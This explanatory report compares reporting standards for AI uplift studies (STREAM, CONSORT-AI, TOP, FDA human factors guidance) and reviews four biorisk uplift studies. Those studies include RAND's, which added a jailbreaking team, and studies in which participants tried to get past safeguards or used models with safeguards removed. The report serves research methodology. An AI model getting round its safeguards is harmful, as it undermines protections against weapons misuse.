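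A little arithmetic shows how odd the 96% is. Let *t* be the share of tested hypotheses that are true and *p* the average statistical power, and suppose that 5% of false hypotheses pass the test by luck. The share of positive results should then be

*t* × *p* + (1 − *t*) × 0.05

If psychologists tested only true hypotheses (*t* = 1), they would still need an average power of 96% to get 96% positive results. Few fields have average power close to that level. If half of the hypotheses were true and the power were 80%, the formula would give 42.5% positive results, close to the figure for Registered Reports.

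The 52-point gap still doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because researchers choose when to use it. They may use it for their riskier ideas or for replications of findings they already doubt, which would produce more negative results under any system. Scheel and colleagues call less publication bias, fewer false positives or both a plausible factor in the difference. That seems about right, because the choice of hypotheses might explain a low rate of positive results in Registered Reports but can't easily explain such a high rate in other papers.

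Registered Reports delay a study because it has to wait for the reviewers. The format also relies largely on the journal's ordinary rules for how the study is described, so a well-planned study can still be published with too little information about who took part.

### Vague plans and strict plans

The most common complaint about analysis plans is that they are too vague to constrain researchers. Brodeur and colleagues largely agree in the published version of their paper, reporting that registration frequently comes without an analysis plan, or without enough detail to limit what researchers do once they have the data. But they had also found less p-hacking where the plan was complete, which is a reason to write better plans.

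Other researchers worry that a plan detailed enough to bind them will also stop them from exploring their data. Suppose the choir team notices that the chatbot helped people over 50 a great deal and hardly helped anyone else. The team had not planned to look at age, but it should still report the finding.

The usual reply is that the team can publish the finding if it admits that it thought of the comparison afterward. *Pre-Registration in Experimental Economics*, an editorial policy for one journal section, makes this a rule by requiring authors to label each submission as hypothesis-generating or hypothesis-testing. They must also describe the data from any pilot studies or explain why they will not.

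The reply is correct about what the rules allow, but editors and readers may discount anything labelled exploratory, and authors know it. An uplift study could lose a valuable finding this way, since its most important result might be a way of using the system that nobody on the team had thought of. That is a reason to read exploratory findings with more interest, but it doesn't justify letting authors present them as planned.

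### A menu of policies for journals

The Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) Guidelines are for journals, which choose the parts they want to adopt. The first version, from 2015, had eight standards (Grant et al., 2026). One of several reasons Corker (2025) gave for the revision in the talk *TOP 2025* was that scoring against the guidelines had proved unreliable, which suggested that some of the standards were unclear. Anyone drafting a new standard could test each item before adopting it by having two people score the same report against it and seeing if they agree.

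The 2025 version has three parts. The first covers research practices: registering the study, sharing the protocol, analysis plan, materials, data and code, and following a reporting checklist. The second covers checks on a paper's results by someone other than its authors. The third covers studies designed to verify a claim, such as replications and Registered Reports.

Each research practice now has the same three levels, which Mellor, Corker and Stewart list as "disclosure", "share and cite" and "certify". For an analysis plan, authors at the first level state whether they had one. At the second, they post it publicly and cite it, and at the third, someone independent confirms that they met the requirement.

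Authors can meet the first level by stating that they had no plan. Even this is more than many model reports disclose, and it is useful to readers. The larger gap is that TOP doesn't list what a study report should describe, so authors have to use a checklist for their own kind of study.

### Standards for software engineering experiments

Software engineering researchers have for decades run experiments much like uplift studies, but testing new programming tools instead of chatbots. SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), began publishing its empirical standards in 2020, with a separate standard for each kind of study. Each standard sorts its criteria into essential, desirable and extraordinary.

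Researchers who run an experiment with human participants must describe the participants and their relevant experience, the tasks and materials, and how they measured the outcomes. They must use random assignment and explain how, or give a compelling reason not to. They must also justify the sample size and report effect sizes with confidence intervals.

One requirement, which there was less reason to include in CONSORT, is that researchers describe the programs used in the experiment, explain why they chose them, and disclose any confusion between the effect of the program and the effect of the tool. For example, if every programmer with the AI tool works on a calculator app and every programmer without it works on a booking system, the first group may finish sooner just because the calculator is easier. An uplift study that gives each group a different task has the same weakness.

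The standards also list criticisms that reviewers should not make. For instance, a reviewer should not reject an experiment simply because the participants were students, since whether students are suitable depends on the question. This is sensible, because authors will admit fewer ordinary limitations if reviewers punish them for doing so.

SIGSOFT cannot impose its standards, so they apply only where a journal or conference tells its reviewers to use them. The standards do not list advance registration among the essential criteria for an experiment.

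### What a score can be taken to mean

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* are much older, dating back to the 1950s. Three American associations, for educational research, psychology and educational measurement, publish them jointly, and the current edition is from 2014. Their first principle is that validity applies to interpretations of test scores, not to the test itself. Test developers must state each interpretation they intend and give evidence for it.

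An employer may take a pass on a bookkeeping exam to mean that someone can keep a small shop's books, while a college may take it to mean that the person will do well in an accounting degree. These interpretations need separate evidence. Showing that the exam covers the right topics supports the first more than the second. Other kinds of evidence include how people arrive at their answers, how consistent answers are across questions, how scores relate to other measures, and the consequences of using the test.

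If people are likely to interpret the scores in a way that nobody has checked, the developers must say so and warn against it. Uplift studies would benefit from the same rule. Somebody will quote the choir result as evidence that the chatbot turns novices into treasurers, and the team can warn against that interpretation in its report.

No agency enforces the testing standards as a whole, though American courts and education officials have relied on them when judging particular tests. The standards don't specify how much evidence of validity is enough. The developer usually presents that evidence in a technical manual, so the organisation selling the test also argues for its validity.

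### Representative users and critical tasks

Of the studies that regulators already review, the human factors test of a medical device is the closest to an uplift study. A manufacturer that wants to sell an infusion pump in the United States recruits people like its future users and watches them use the pump. The concern is that a pump that works perfectly can still hurt someone if the nurse presses the wrong button.

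The FDA published its main guidance on these tests in 2016 and revised it in August 2026. Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, finds the process itself largely unchanged. The tests centre on critical tasks, which are those that could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. The FDA's 2016 guidance asks manufacturers to:

- recruit people who represent the intended users, and leave out their own employees except in rare cases;
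- define success for each task before testing begins;
- give participants about as much training as real users would get, and let some time pass before the test so that they can forget some of it;
- rely on observation to judge success, because people may not notice their own mistakes;
- interview participants afterward about every error they made.

The staff record use errors. They also record close calls, in which someone makes a mistake but corrects it in time. In a hypothetical case from the guidance, three participants start to flush a line while it is still connected to the patient, and the observers can't tell why. In interviews, the three say the options on the screen confused them, and two participants who made no error mention the same confusion. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again, and nobody repeats the mistake.

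A manufacturer cannot skip the second test by promising clearer instructions or more training. It needs data showing that the change works.

The FDA's minimum is usually 15 people for each distinct group of users, so a device for both nurses and patients needs at least 30. The FDA bases this figure on an experiment in which 60 people used a piece of software. Samples of 15 of those people found 97% of the known problems on average, and the worst sample found 90%. The FDA acknowledges that a statistically correct number would be extremely hard to work out.

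Fifteen participants are enough to find common problems but too few to measure how often they occur. An error that one user in ten makes has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 participants, while an error that one in fifty makes has only a 26% chance. If all 15 do a task perfectly, the true error rate could still be as high as 18% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The small sample matters less here because the guidance treats the test as mainly qualitative and sets no acceptable error rate. It would be a serious flaw in an uplift study, which is meant to measure the size of an effect.

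### What the FDA expects to read

FDA's draft guidance *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022) set out eight sections for a full human factors report: the conclusion, the users and their training, the device's interface, known problems with similar devices, earlier tests, an analysis of what could go wrong, the critical tasks, and the final test. The manufacturer attaches the full protocol and samples of its scripts and forms. The FDA finalised the guidance in May 2026, and its staff described much the same contents at a briefing that July.

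The report must also deal with the risks that remain. In another of the FDA's examples, some participants skipped the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger for a blood test. They had read the warning and knew about the risk of infection, but one said, "that's just not how I do it". Changing the device is unlikely to fix that, so the manufacturer has to report the error and argue that the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

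Under the draft guidance, any new device with a critical task needed the full report. The final version no longer requires it for all of them. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*, describes an added decision point at which the manufacturer considers how complex the interface is, how long similar ones have been in use and how well existing safeguards work. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of the July briefing, gives the example of a new lancet whose blade retracts after one use. The lancet involves critical tasks, but its design is simple and familiar, so a written rationale is enough. A pump with a new touchscreen needs the full report.

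The guidance is formally only advice, but manufacturers have good reason to follow it because the FDA also decides whether the device may go on sale. They don't normally have to submit all the raw data, but they must generally let an FDA investigator see the records they are required to keep. The public doesn't normally see the full report.

A human factors test has no control group, so it cannot show whether people do better with the device than without it, but its report explains why failures happened, which a comparison of pass rates does not. In the choir study, 45 people failed despite having the chatbot, and the 25% pass rate does not show why. A better model might help them pass next year if most of them failed because the chatbot misread faded receipts, but it might not if they ran out of time.

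### Common ground and differences

TOP relies on other checklists to specify what a report should contain. The other documents all call for some account of how many people took part, what they did and what the researchers measured. They differ on when a plan must exist, whether a comparison group is required, and who can reject the work.

| Document | What researchers must describe | Plan fixed before the results? | Comparison group? | Who can refuse |
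|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT and CONSORT (medicine) | Patients, treatments, outcomes, analysis, harms | Yes | Yes | Ethics committees, funders, journals |
| AEA registry (economics) | Design, outcomes, sample size, dates; an optional plan adds the analysis | Encouraged, but late entries count | Yes, by random assignment | AEA journals, for field experiments |
| Registered Reports (psychology) | Hypotheses, methods, analysis | Yes, and reviewers must approve it | Depends on the study | The journal, before data collection |
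| TOP 2025 (many sciences) | Whatever the field's own checklist contains | Depends on what the journal adopts | No rule | Journals |
| SIGSOFT standards (software engineering) | Participants, tasks, materials, assignment, effect sizes | Not essential | Yes, for experiments | Journals and conferences that use them |
| Testing standards (education and psychology) | Each intended reading of a score, the evidence for it, the people tested | No general rule | No general rule | Nobody directly |
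| Human factors report (medical devices) | Users, tasks, training, use errors, remaining risks | Yes, including what counts as success on each task | No | The FDA |

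## Reporting standards written for AI evaluations, and where they stop

People who test AI models have been writing their own reporting standards since about 2019. Most of these standards cover tests in which the model works alone, so only some of their requirements apply to an uplift study.

### Model cards

In 2019 the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a "model card" with each new model, giving its basic details and test results. No later proposal has been as widely adopted, and some companies still use the name for their model reports.

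The model card format leaves developers a good deal of freedom in how they describe each test. As a result, McCaslin and colleagues found little consistency between model reports. Some developers claim that a model scores above the human average without saying which humans they mean. Others use modified versions of published benchmarks without clearly explaining the changes.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and such checklists are now common at conferences in the field. Authors have to describe their models, data, code and experiments. Conferences can enforce this by rejecting papers, but a company can publish a model report on its own website without outside approval.

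### How STREAM works

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) came out in August 2025 and is much more specific. It has 28 criteria in six categories and covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. Its drafts went to 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

| Category | Criteria | Examples of what the report must state |
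|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test relates to, and what score would be worrying |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what marked the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards in place, how the testers tried to get its best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores and their uncertainty |
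| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people did on the same test, or why no people took it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The developer's conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results before release |

Some of the criteria are alternatives. Which ones apply depends, for example, on whether a test has human or automated markers and whether it has a human baseline. At most 23 criteria therefore apply to any one test.

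On each criterion, a report scores 1 if it includes all of the minimum information and at least most of the further details listed, 0.5 if it includes only the minimum, and 0 if it includes less than that. The information must be in the model report itself, so a report gets no credit for human expert scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

Suppose a chatbot's maker publishes this entry about a bookkeeping benchmark. (STREAM doesn't cover bookkeeping, but the three criteria used here would apply equally well to it.)

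*We tested the model once on 100 of the folders in our bookkeeping test. It produced correct accounts for 82% of them (95% confidence interval 73 to 88). Professional bookkeepers, who earned a bonus for each correct set, averaged 76%.*

| Criterion | Minimum | Further details for full credit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval with its level: given | The number of runs: given (one) | 1 |
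| Number of items | How many the model attempted: given | The size of the full test and how the developer chose the 100: missing | 0.5 |
| Conditions for the human baseline | The time and resources people had: missing | How the developer motivated them: given. How long they typically took: missing | 0 |

The bonus earns no credit, because details from the full-credit list can't make up for a missing minimum requirement. The missing facts matter more, since the model's six-point lead would mean very little if the bookkeepers had ten minutes per folder and no calculator.

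The entry scores 1.5 out of 3, but McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every STREAM criterion. They included half points to recognise partial efforts.

Before publishing the standard, the team also had five people use a near-final draft to score two recent model reports, then clarified the wording in response to their comments. The TOP Guidelines turned out to need this kind of check.

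### Three model reports graded

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to OpenAI's report for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They chose these three partly because few available reports were more detailed.

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the minimum for at least one test, and for eight of those 16, at least one report earned full credit. No report met the minimum for the other seven criteria. For instance, no report gave an example question from any of the tests or specified what results would have overturned its conclusions.

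The reports met fewer criteria for individual tests than those totals suggest. The Gemini report met at most 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to any one test, and the Claude report at most 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The companies also left out different details. For example, all three used a version of the same virology test, but only Google gave confidence intervals for it, and only the other two gave human scores.

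That virology test also shows how a small detail can change what a result seems to mean. The o3 report gave a score of 59% for both o3 and an earlier model, o1, which looks like no progress at all. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder format, in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which format it used, but not that the easier one might hide an improvement. (SecureBio published its recommendation of the harder format only after the o3 report came out, and the two versions had slightly different questions.)

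Reed and two colleagues did the grading. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, and all three then settled the disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. But all three had helped write STREAM, so their grades don't show whether outsiders would score the reports the same way. And because the reports came out before STREAM, the grades can't show whether the standard has changed what developers publish.

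The Claude report also described a controlled trial of whether AI helped people plan how to acquire biological weapons. Reed and colleagues did not grade that part, because STREAM's criteria don't cover uplift studies.

### STREAM's appendix on uplift studies

STREAM's material on uplift studies is an appendix of "preliminary guidance", based on interviews with several people who had run such studies. It covers task design, the choice of participants, the treatment and control groups, and participants' skill with AI. For each topic, it describes some difficulties and makes provisional recommendations, such as stating what the team meant by "novice" and what training participants had in using AI.

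This is useful advice from people with relevant experience, and much of it covers issues that CONSORT's drafters had no reason to consider. But it doesn't define a minimum or full credit, and it has no scores, so if a developer followed half of it, nobody could say whether the report had met the standard.

The recommendations also don't cover how participants were randomly assigned access to the AI, how many people dropped out of each group, or what each group's results were. For such details, the appendix refers researchers to CONSORT, SPIRIT, the ICH guideline on statistics and the economists' registry.

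McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the 28 criteria to matter for uplift studies too, but warn that meeting them is not enough. The criteria on the model's version and safeguards, for example, would carry over almost unchanged. The criteria on human baselines need more care than they appear to.

### Why a human baseline is not a control group

Wei and colleagues' 2025 paper on human baselines provides a checklist for studies that measure how well people do on a test, so that a model's score can be compared with theirs. STREAM relies on this paper for its criteria on baselines and refers readers to it for further guidance. McCaslin and colleagues cite it on several common faults. Developers sometimes give people a shortened version of the test, which makes their scores harder to compare with the model's. Many baselines also come from so few people that the human score is little more than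 a rough guess. Wei and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many people a baseline needs.

All of this would improve an uplift study's report, but baselines and uplift studies measure different things. In the bookkeeping benchmark, the professionals' 76% is a baseline, which shows that the model can do the task about as well as a professional, at least under that test's conditions. The choir study instead compares novices who have the chatbot with novices who don't.

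The chatbot raised the novices' pass rate by 15 percentage points, which the choir team found by comparing them with a control group. If the team had compared its chatbot users only with the professionals, it would have found that 25% of the novices produced correct accounts, while the bookkeepers got an average of 76% of their folders right. It might then have concluded that the chatbot was not much use.

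Using novices for the baseline would not fix this. The team could have tested 60 novices without AI a year earlier and compared this year's chatbot users with them, but the earlier group might have come from a different college or been paid less, and would have searched a slightly different internet. Any of these differences could produce a gap between the groups even if the chatbot had no effect.

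A baseline study has only one group of people, so its report doesn't need to explain how people were assigned to groups or compare dropout between them. A developer could follow a baseline checklist perfectly and still omit the facts that determine whether an uplift result can be trusted.

### Clinical trials of AI tools

Medicine has had a reporting standard for randomized trials of AI since 2020. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the CONSORT checklist, and SPIRIT-AI is its counterpart for trial protocols. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 framework, the items added to CONSORT include the version of the algorithm and how people worked with it. Under SPIRIT-AI, researchers also state in advance what the system is for, what data it takes as input and how they will handle updates.

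Of the standards already in use, CONSORT-AI comes closest to what an uplift study needs. It keeps all of CONSORT's reporting requirements, including those for random assignment, blinding and the flow diagram.

Publishing CONSORT-AI has not been enough to make researchers follow it. A 2022 review in *JAMA Network Open* found that none of 41 randomized trials of machine-learning tools in health care met every CONSORT-AI item. A trial could fall short by missing a single item, so the result doesn't show how bad the reports were. But it suggests that without an editor to enforce a checklist, researchers will follow it only in part, as they did with CONSORT itself.

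Both extensions also fit uplift studies imperfectly. *Principles and Guidelines* objects that they assume a medical setting and an unchanging treatment. A program that marks suspicious spots on a scan will mark the same spots whichever doctor ordered the scan, so a report can describe the treatment fairly well by naming the version and explaining what the doctor sees. A chatbot's answers, however, depend on the user's questions, so people using the same version of the same system can receive very different amounts of help. In the choir study, one member of the treatment group may upload all forty receipts and check each total, while another asks a single vague question and gives up.

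### Thirty-three guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines* was written specifically for uplift studies, which it calls "AI evaluation RCTs". Its five principles are the four kinds of validity described at the start, plus transparency. It sets out 33 guidelines under these principles, each with steps to follow, a rationale and the stage of research it applies to.

The principle on transparency has four levels. The first three (disclosure, sharing and independent verification) closely resemble those in the TOP Guidelines. The fourth is about whether the result holds up, which the framework divides into three checks:

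- Reproducibility: another statistician runs the choir team's own analysis on its data and also gets 15 points.
- Robustness: the statistician tries a different but reasonable analysis, such as adjusting for the arithmetic test, and reaches the same conclusion.
- Replicability: another team repeats the study with new participants.

A result can pass one of these checks and fail another. The framework cites a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34% came close to its numbers. The framework recommends that researchers make stronger causal claims only as more of these checks are done. That is sensible, but few results in new models' reports will be replicated.

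The framework's template for a claim may be its most useful part. Researchers fill in seven blanks: the people and the task, the AI access they were assigned, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison, the study period, and the limits beyond which the claim needs more evidence. A reader who knows the template can quickly see that "Novices with the chatbot were 2.5 times as likely to succeed" is missing the confidence interval, the comparison, the period and the limits.

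The template has no blank for the patients who dropped out or for the analysis that was planned, so the company with the migraine tablet could fill in every blank and still announce a gain of 16 points.

A more basic problem with the full list as a reporting standard is that it mixes rules for running a study with rules for describing it. By its own labels, 24 of the 33 guidelines apply to reporting, and 20 of those also apply to design. One example is the threshold for statistical significance, which the framework sets at 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects instead of the usual 0.05. The choir result would miss this threshold. Its p-value is about 0.03, meaning that a difference at least that large would turn up about 3% of the time if the chatbot had no effect. For an 80% chance of meeting the 0.005 threshold, the team would need roughly 170 people in each group, compared with roughly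 100 under the usual rule.

The case for the stricter threshold of 0.005 is reasonable in a young field where a false alarm could influence policy. But a team that used 0.05 and said so has reported its study properly, and a reader who prefers 0.005 can apply it to the published p-value.

None of the 33 guidelines on the list explicitly requires researchers to state which model version they tested. The paper recommends keeping the version fixed during a study and mentions it in an example of good disclosure, but someone who used only the list as a checklist could leave the version out of their report.

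*Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that other researchers have not systematically reviewed its new framework, and that nobody has piloted it or measured whether following it improves studies. The paper says the parts adapted for AI need expert review and testing before anyone uses them to design studies, judge existing ones or inform policy, although it proposes roughly the same uses a few pages earlier. It also discloses that a language model suggested some of the candidate guidelines, which the human authors then selected and revised.

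The paper argues against adopting a short version first because the guidelines depend on each other. For example, registering a study offers little protection if the researchers don't disclose all the outcomes. The economists' experience supports this, since registered trials without a complete analysis plan looked no better than unregistered ones. But that doesn't mean all 33 guidelines have to be adopted together. A team that states its model version and dropout numbers has told readers something useful even if it never interviewed participants about how they used the AI. The paper also accepts that institutions could later turn selected guidelines into minimum reporting requirements.

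### Official guidance since 2025

Government bodies have since also begun to publish guidance, so far mainly on automated tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted practices for benchmark tests of language models and took comments until 31 March 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A companion NIST document covers the statistics of benchmark scores, using 22 models as its example. In August 2026 NIST released another draft, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments of AI systems.

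In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance that builds on NIST's benchmark draft. The guidance does not cover human uplift studies, red-teaming or several other kinds of test, though the network may address them in later publications. For uplift studies, it refers readers to RAND's 2025 suggestions, which RAND describes as preliminary and which cover the design, running and documentation of AI evaluations in general.

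Independent testers have their own standards. SecureBio, which also assesses models before release, follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard and adds its own principles to keep its assessments independent and transparent.

### Which document covers what

CONSORT and its AI extension cover the experiment well but omit reporting of the model's safeguards, which STREAM covers. *Principles and Guidelines* also covers most of the experiment, but it covers the AI system less well. In the table, "yes" means the document requires or recommends reporting the item. The table leaves out the official guidance on automated tests.

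| Feature of an uplift study | STREAM's 28 criteria | STREAM's appendix on uplift | CONSORT 2025 with CONSORT-AI | *Principles and Guidelines* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Yes | The model, but not its version | Yes | Only in an example |
| Safeguards in place | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| What the control group could use | No | Discussed, but not in its recommendations | Yes | Yes |
| Time allowed | For human baselines | Only as a possible limitation | Yes, as part of the treatment | As the study period in the template |
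| Who took part | For human baselines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Participants' experience with AI | No | Yes | In part | Yes |
| How chance decided the groups | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contamination | No | Yes | In part, under other treatments received | Yes |
| Dropouts from each group | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who marked the work, and whether they knew the groups | Yes, for answers to a benchmark | No | Whether they knew the groups | Yes |
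| Primary outcome chosen in advance | No, only thresholds for risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Results for both groups, with confidence intervals | No, only for the model and any human baseline | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the result means for the model's risk | Yes | No | No | Only in general terms |

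## What published uplift studies disclose and omit

No standard covers everything a reader needs from an uplift study, so each research team decides what to disclose. Four studies of whether AI could help people cause biological harm show how much those decisions vary. RAND and OpenAI each published one in January 2024. Anthropic reported a third in 2025, and a team based mainly at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, published the fourth in February 2026.

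Readers should be able to find ten facts about each study: the question, any registration, the AI version, its safeguards, the control condition, the participants, the time allowed, the size of each group, the result with its uncertainty, and any rule violations. For the choir study, all ten would fit on one page.

Four hand-picked reports can't show how common any omission is. Even a complete collection of published reports would leave out the studies kept most secret. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers in mid-2025, nine had been published and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the other three because of proprietary or security concerns.

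### Two studies that found no significant effect

In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. The main comparison had 12 teams. Four had only the internet, and eight had the internet and one of two large language models (LLMs), which the report calls "LLM A" and "LLM B". Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. Experts in biology and security then scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

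Mouton and colleagues found that teams with AI scored slightly lower on average than teams without it, 3.30 against 3.52, with a p-value of 0.64. They don't give a confidence interval for the difference, but they print every team's score, so a reader can calculate one. It runs from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better.

Mouton and colleagues go further and conclude that planning a biological attack was beyond what the existing models could help with. The low scores give this some support, since no team with AI produced a plan in the "satisfactory" range of 7 to 9. But no team without AI did either, and the researchers acknowledge other possible reasons for finding no difference. For instance, the participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, or the study's design may have kept anyone from writing a good plan.

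Readers also can't check which models the conclusion applies to, because the models are identified only by code names. This matters because the two models behaved quite differently. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and one team found it so unhelpful that they went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. When a model refuses to answer, a low score may reflect its safeguards rather than its knowledge.

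After seeing these difficulties, the researchers added a team skilled at jailbreaking, or getting round a model's safeguards. That team's plan scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 (two further teams had tested people with less relevant knowledge). The report discloses enough to show that this score is weak evidence that safeguards had been hiding a real danger. The team started late, and only four experts scored its plan, instead of eight. The experts also did not formally discuss the plan, a step that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by the chat logs, the team probably owed its score mostly to careful reading of published research.

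Publishing raw numbers also lets readers catch small errors. Mouton and colleagues count 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks and report this as 0.0001 percent, but the correct figure is about 0.017 percent. The error doesn't affect the study's result, but readers could not have corrected it from the percentage alone.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group were randomly assigned to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. All participants worked alone on five research tasks in one session of up to five hours, and outside specialists scored their answers without knowing who had used the model.

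On a 10-point scale for accuracy, access to GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons.

OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, which would have made that correction unnecessary. Correcting for many comparisons is good practice when a team has many equally important outcomes, but a team that names one primary outcome in advance can test that outcome without it. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants, and it doesn't mention a registration or say which comparison it planned to treat as the main one. Readers therefore can't tell whether "not significant" is the result of the planned test or of a decision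 made later.

OpenAI's summary is that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift". An upper limit like that calls for a confidence interval. The text doesn't give one, and OpenAI says elsewhere in the publication that a study of this size could detect only very large effects. A moderate effect could easily have escaped it. (OpenAI does provide raw data, so readers can do better than its summary.)

The description of the model is much more careful. OpenAI says the students used a version equivalent to gpt-4-0613, while the experts used a research-only version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. Some students spent much of their time trying to get around the safeguards. The larger gain among experts might therefore come from their knowledge, the more helpful model, or both. OpenAI can't separate these explanations, but it disclosed enough for readers to see the problem.

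Two studies published in the same month found no significant effect. RAND's team thought that the models could not yet help, while OpenAI thought that its model might be helping experts a little. OpenAI suggests that the reasons for the disagreement include its larger sample, its different tasks and its use of a model version without refusals. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, seems right to argue that neither study was conclusive and that both were more useful as guides to future research.

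### Much higher scores, with few details

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop dangerous weapons. The company's tests included a trial of whether Claude helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon.

Anthropic's September 2025 post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* describes an uplift study in about a paragraph. Participants had up to two days to write a plan. The control group had "basic internet resources", and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts marked the plans. People with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes.

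The post includes a chart of the scores, but the text gives no figures. It also leaves out who took part, how many people there were, and how Anthropic decided who would get Claude. Anthropic calls this a controlled trial, but controlled trials aren't always randomized.

Anthropic had already published some of the missing facts in its model report for Claude Opus 4. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, each group had 8 to 10 participants, contracted from the companies SepalAI and Mercor, and the consulting firm Deloitte did the grading. In groups that small, each person's score makes up at least a tenth of the average, so one or two unusually capable people can noticeably change it.

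The hardest conclusion to check is a comparison with earlier work. In a footnote, Anthropic presents its result as an update to a 2023 experiment, clearly RAND's, and attributes the change to better models. Models had improved a great deal by then, but Anthropic had also removed the safeguards, while RAND's teams had struggled with refusals. RAND's participants had up to 80 hours each, compared with two days in Anthropic's study, and they had to plan an entire attack. Different experts marked the plans, using different scales. A reader can't tell how much of the change came from better models and how much from these differences.

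Some judgments about uplift in the same model report don't come from an uplift study. One comes from a benchmark with a human baseline, in which Anthropic compared Claude's answers to 33 questions about biological weapons with those of human experts. No novices used Claude, and Anthropic treated the model working alone as a stand-in for an "uplifted novice". It set the level of concern at matching or beating the experts on more than 80% of the questions. Claude Opus 4 beat them on 17 of the 33. Anthropic disclosed the substitution and warned that the marking wasn't very reliable.

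In another test, an expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days questioning Claude Opus 4 about weapons design. Anthropic concluded that the model was unlikely to help experts to a substantially concerning degree. The expert had also tried an earlier version of Claude, so the test allowed a comparison between models, but it did not include a comparison with experts working without a model.

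### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A good written plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out. In 2024, Anthropic tried to test practical skills in a laboratory pilot of eight people and found no evidence that Claude helped. The participants with only the internet also did surprisingly well, although the procedures were fairly basic. Anthropic then helped sponsor a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an organisation of major AI developers.

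*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) appears to report that study. It describes earlier hands-on experiments, including Anthropic's pilot and work by the UK AI Security Institute, as rare and either very small or short. The 2026 study had 153 participants and lasted eight weeks.

Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many of these "novices" already knew some biology. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks, which together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The team used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate.

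Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI before random assignment. After that, 77 people had AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Two coordinators collected the samples and knew who was in which group. The people who assessed the samples did not, and they knew the participants only by code. (For everyday purposes each participant also had a pseudonym, such as "Wise Wolf".)

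The primary outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is so wide mainly because far fewer people finished than the team expected when planning the study.

People with AI succeeded more often in four of the five individual tasks. The largest apparent benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. That difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who had attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (p = 0.025).

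As with the migraine tablet, the result depends on whether the analysis includes people who dropped out. Hong and colleagues had planned to include everyone in the main analysis, and they reported the results with and without dropouts. Thirteen people dropped out of the group with AI and 12 out of the group without it, so there is less reason to suspect that dropout produced the difference.

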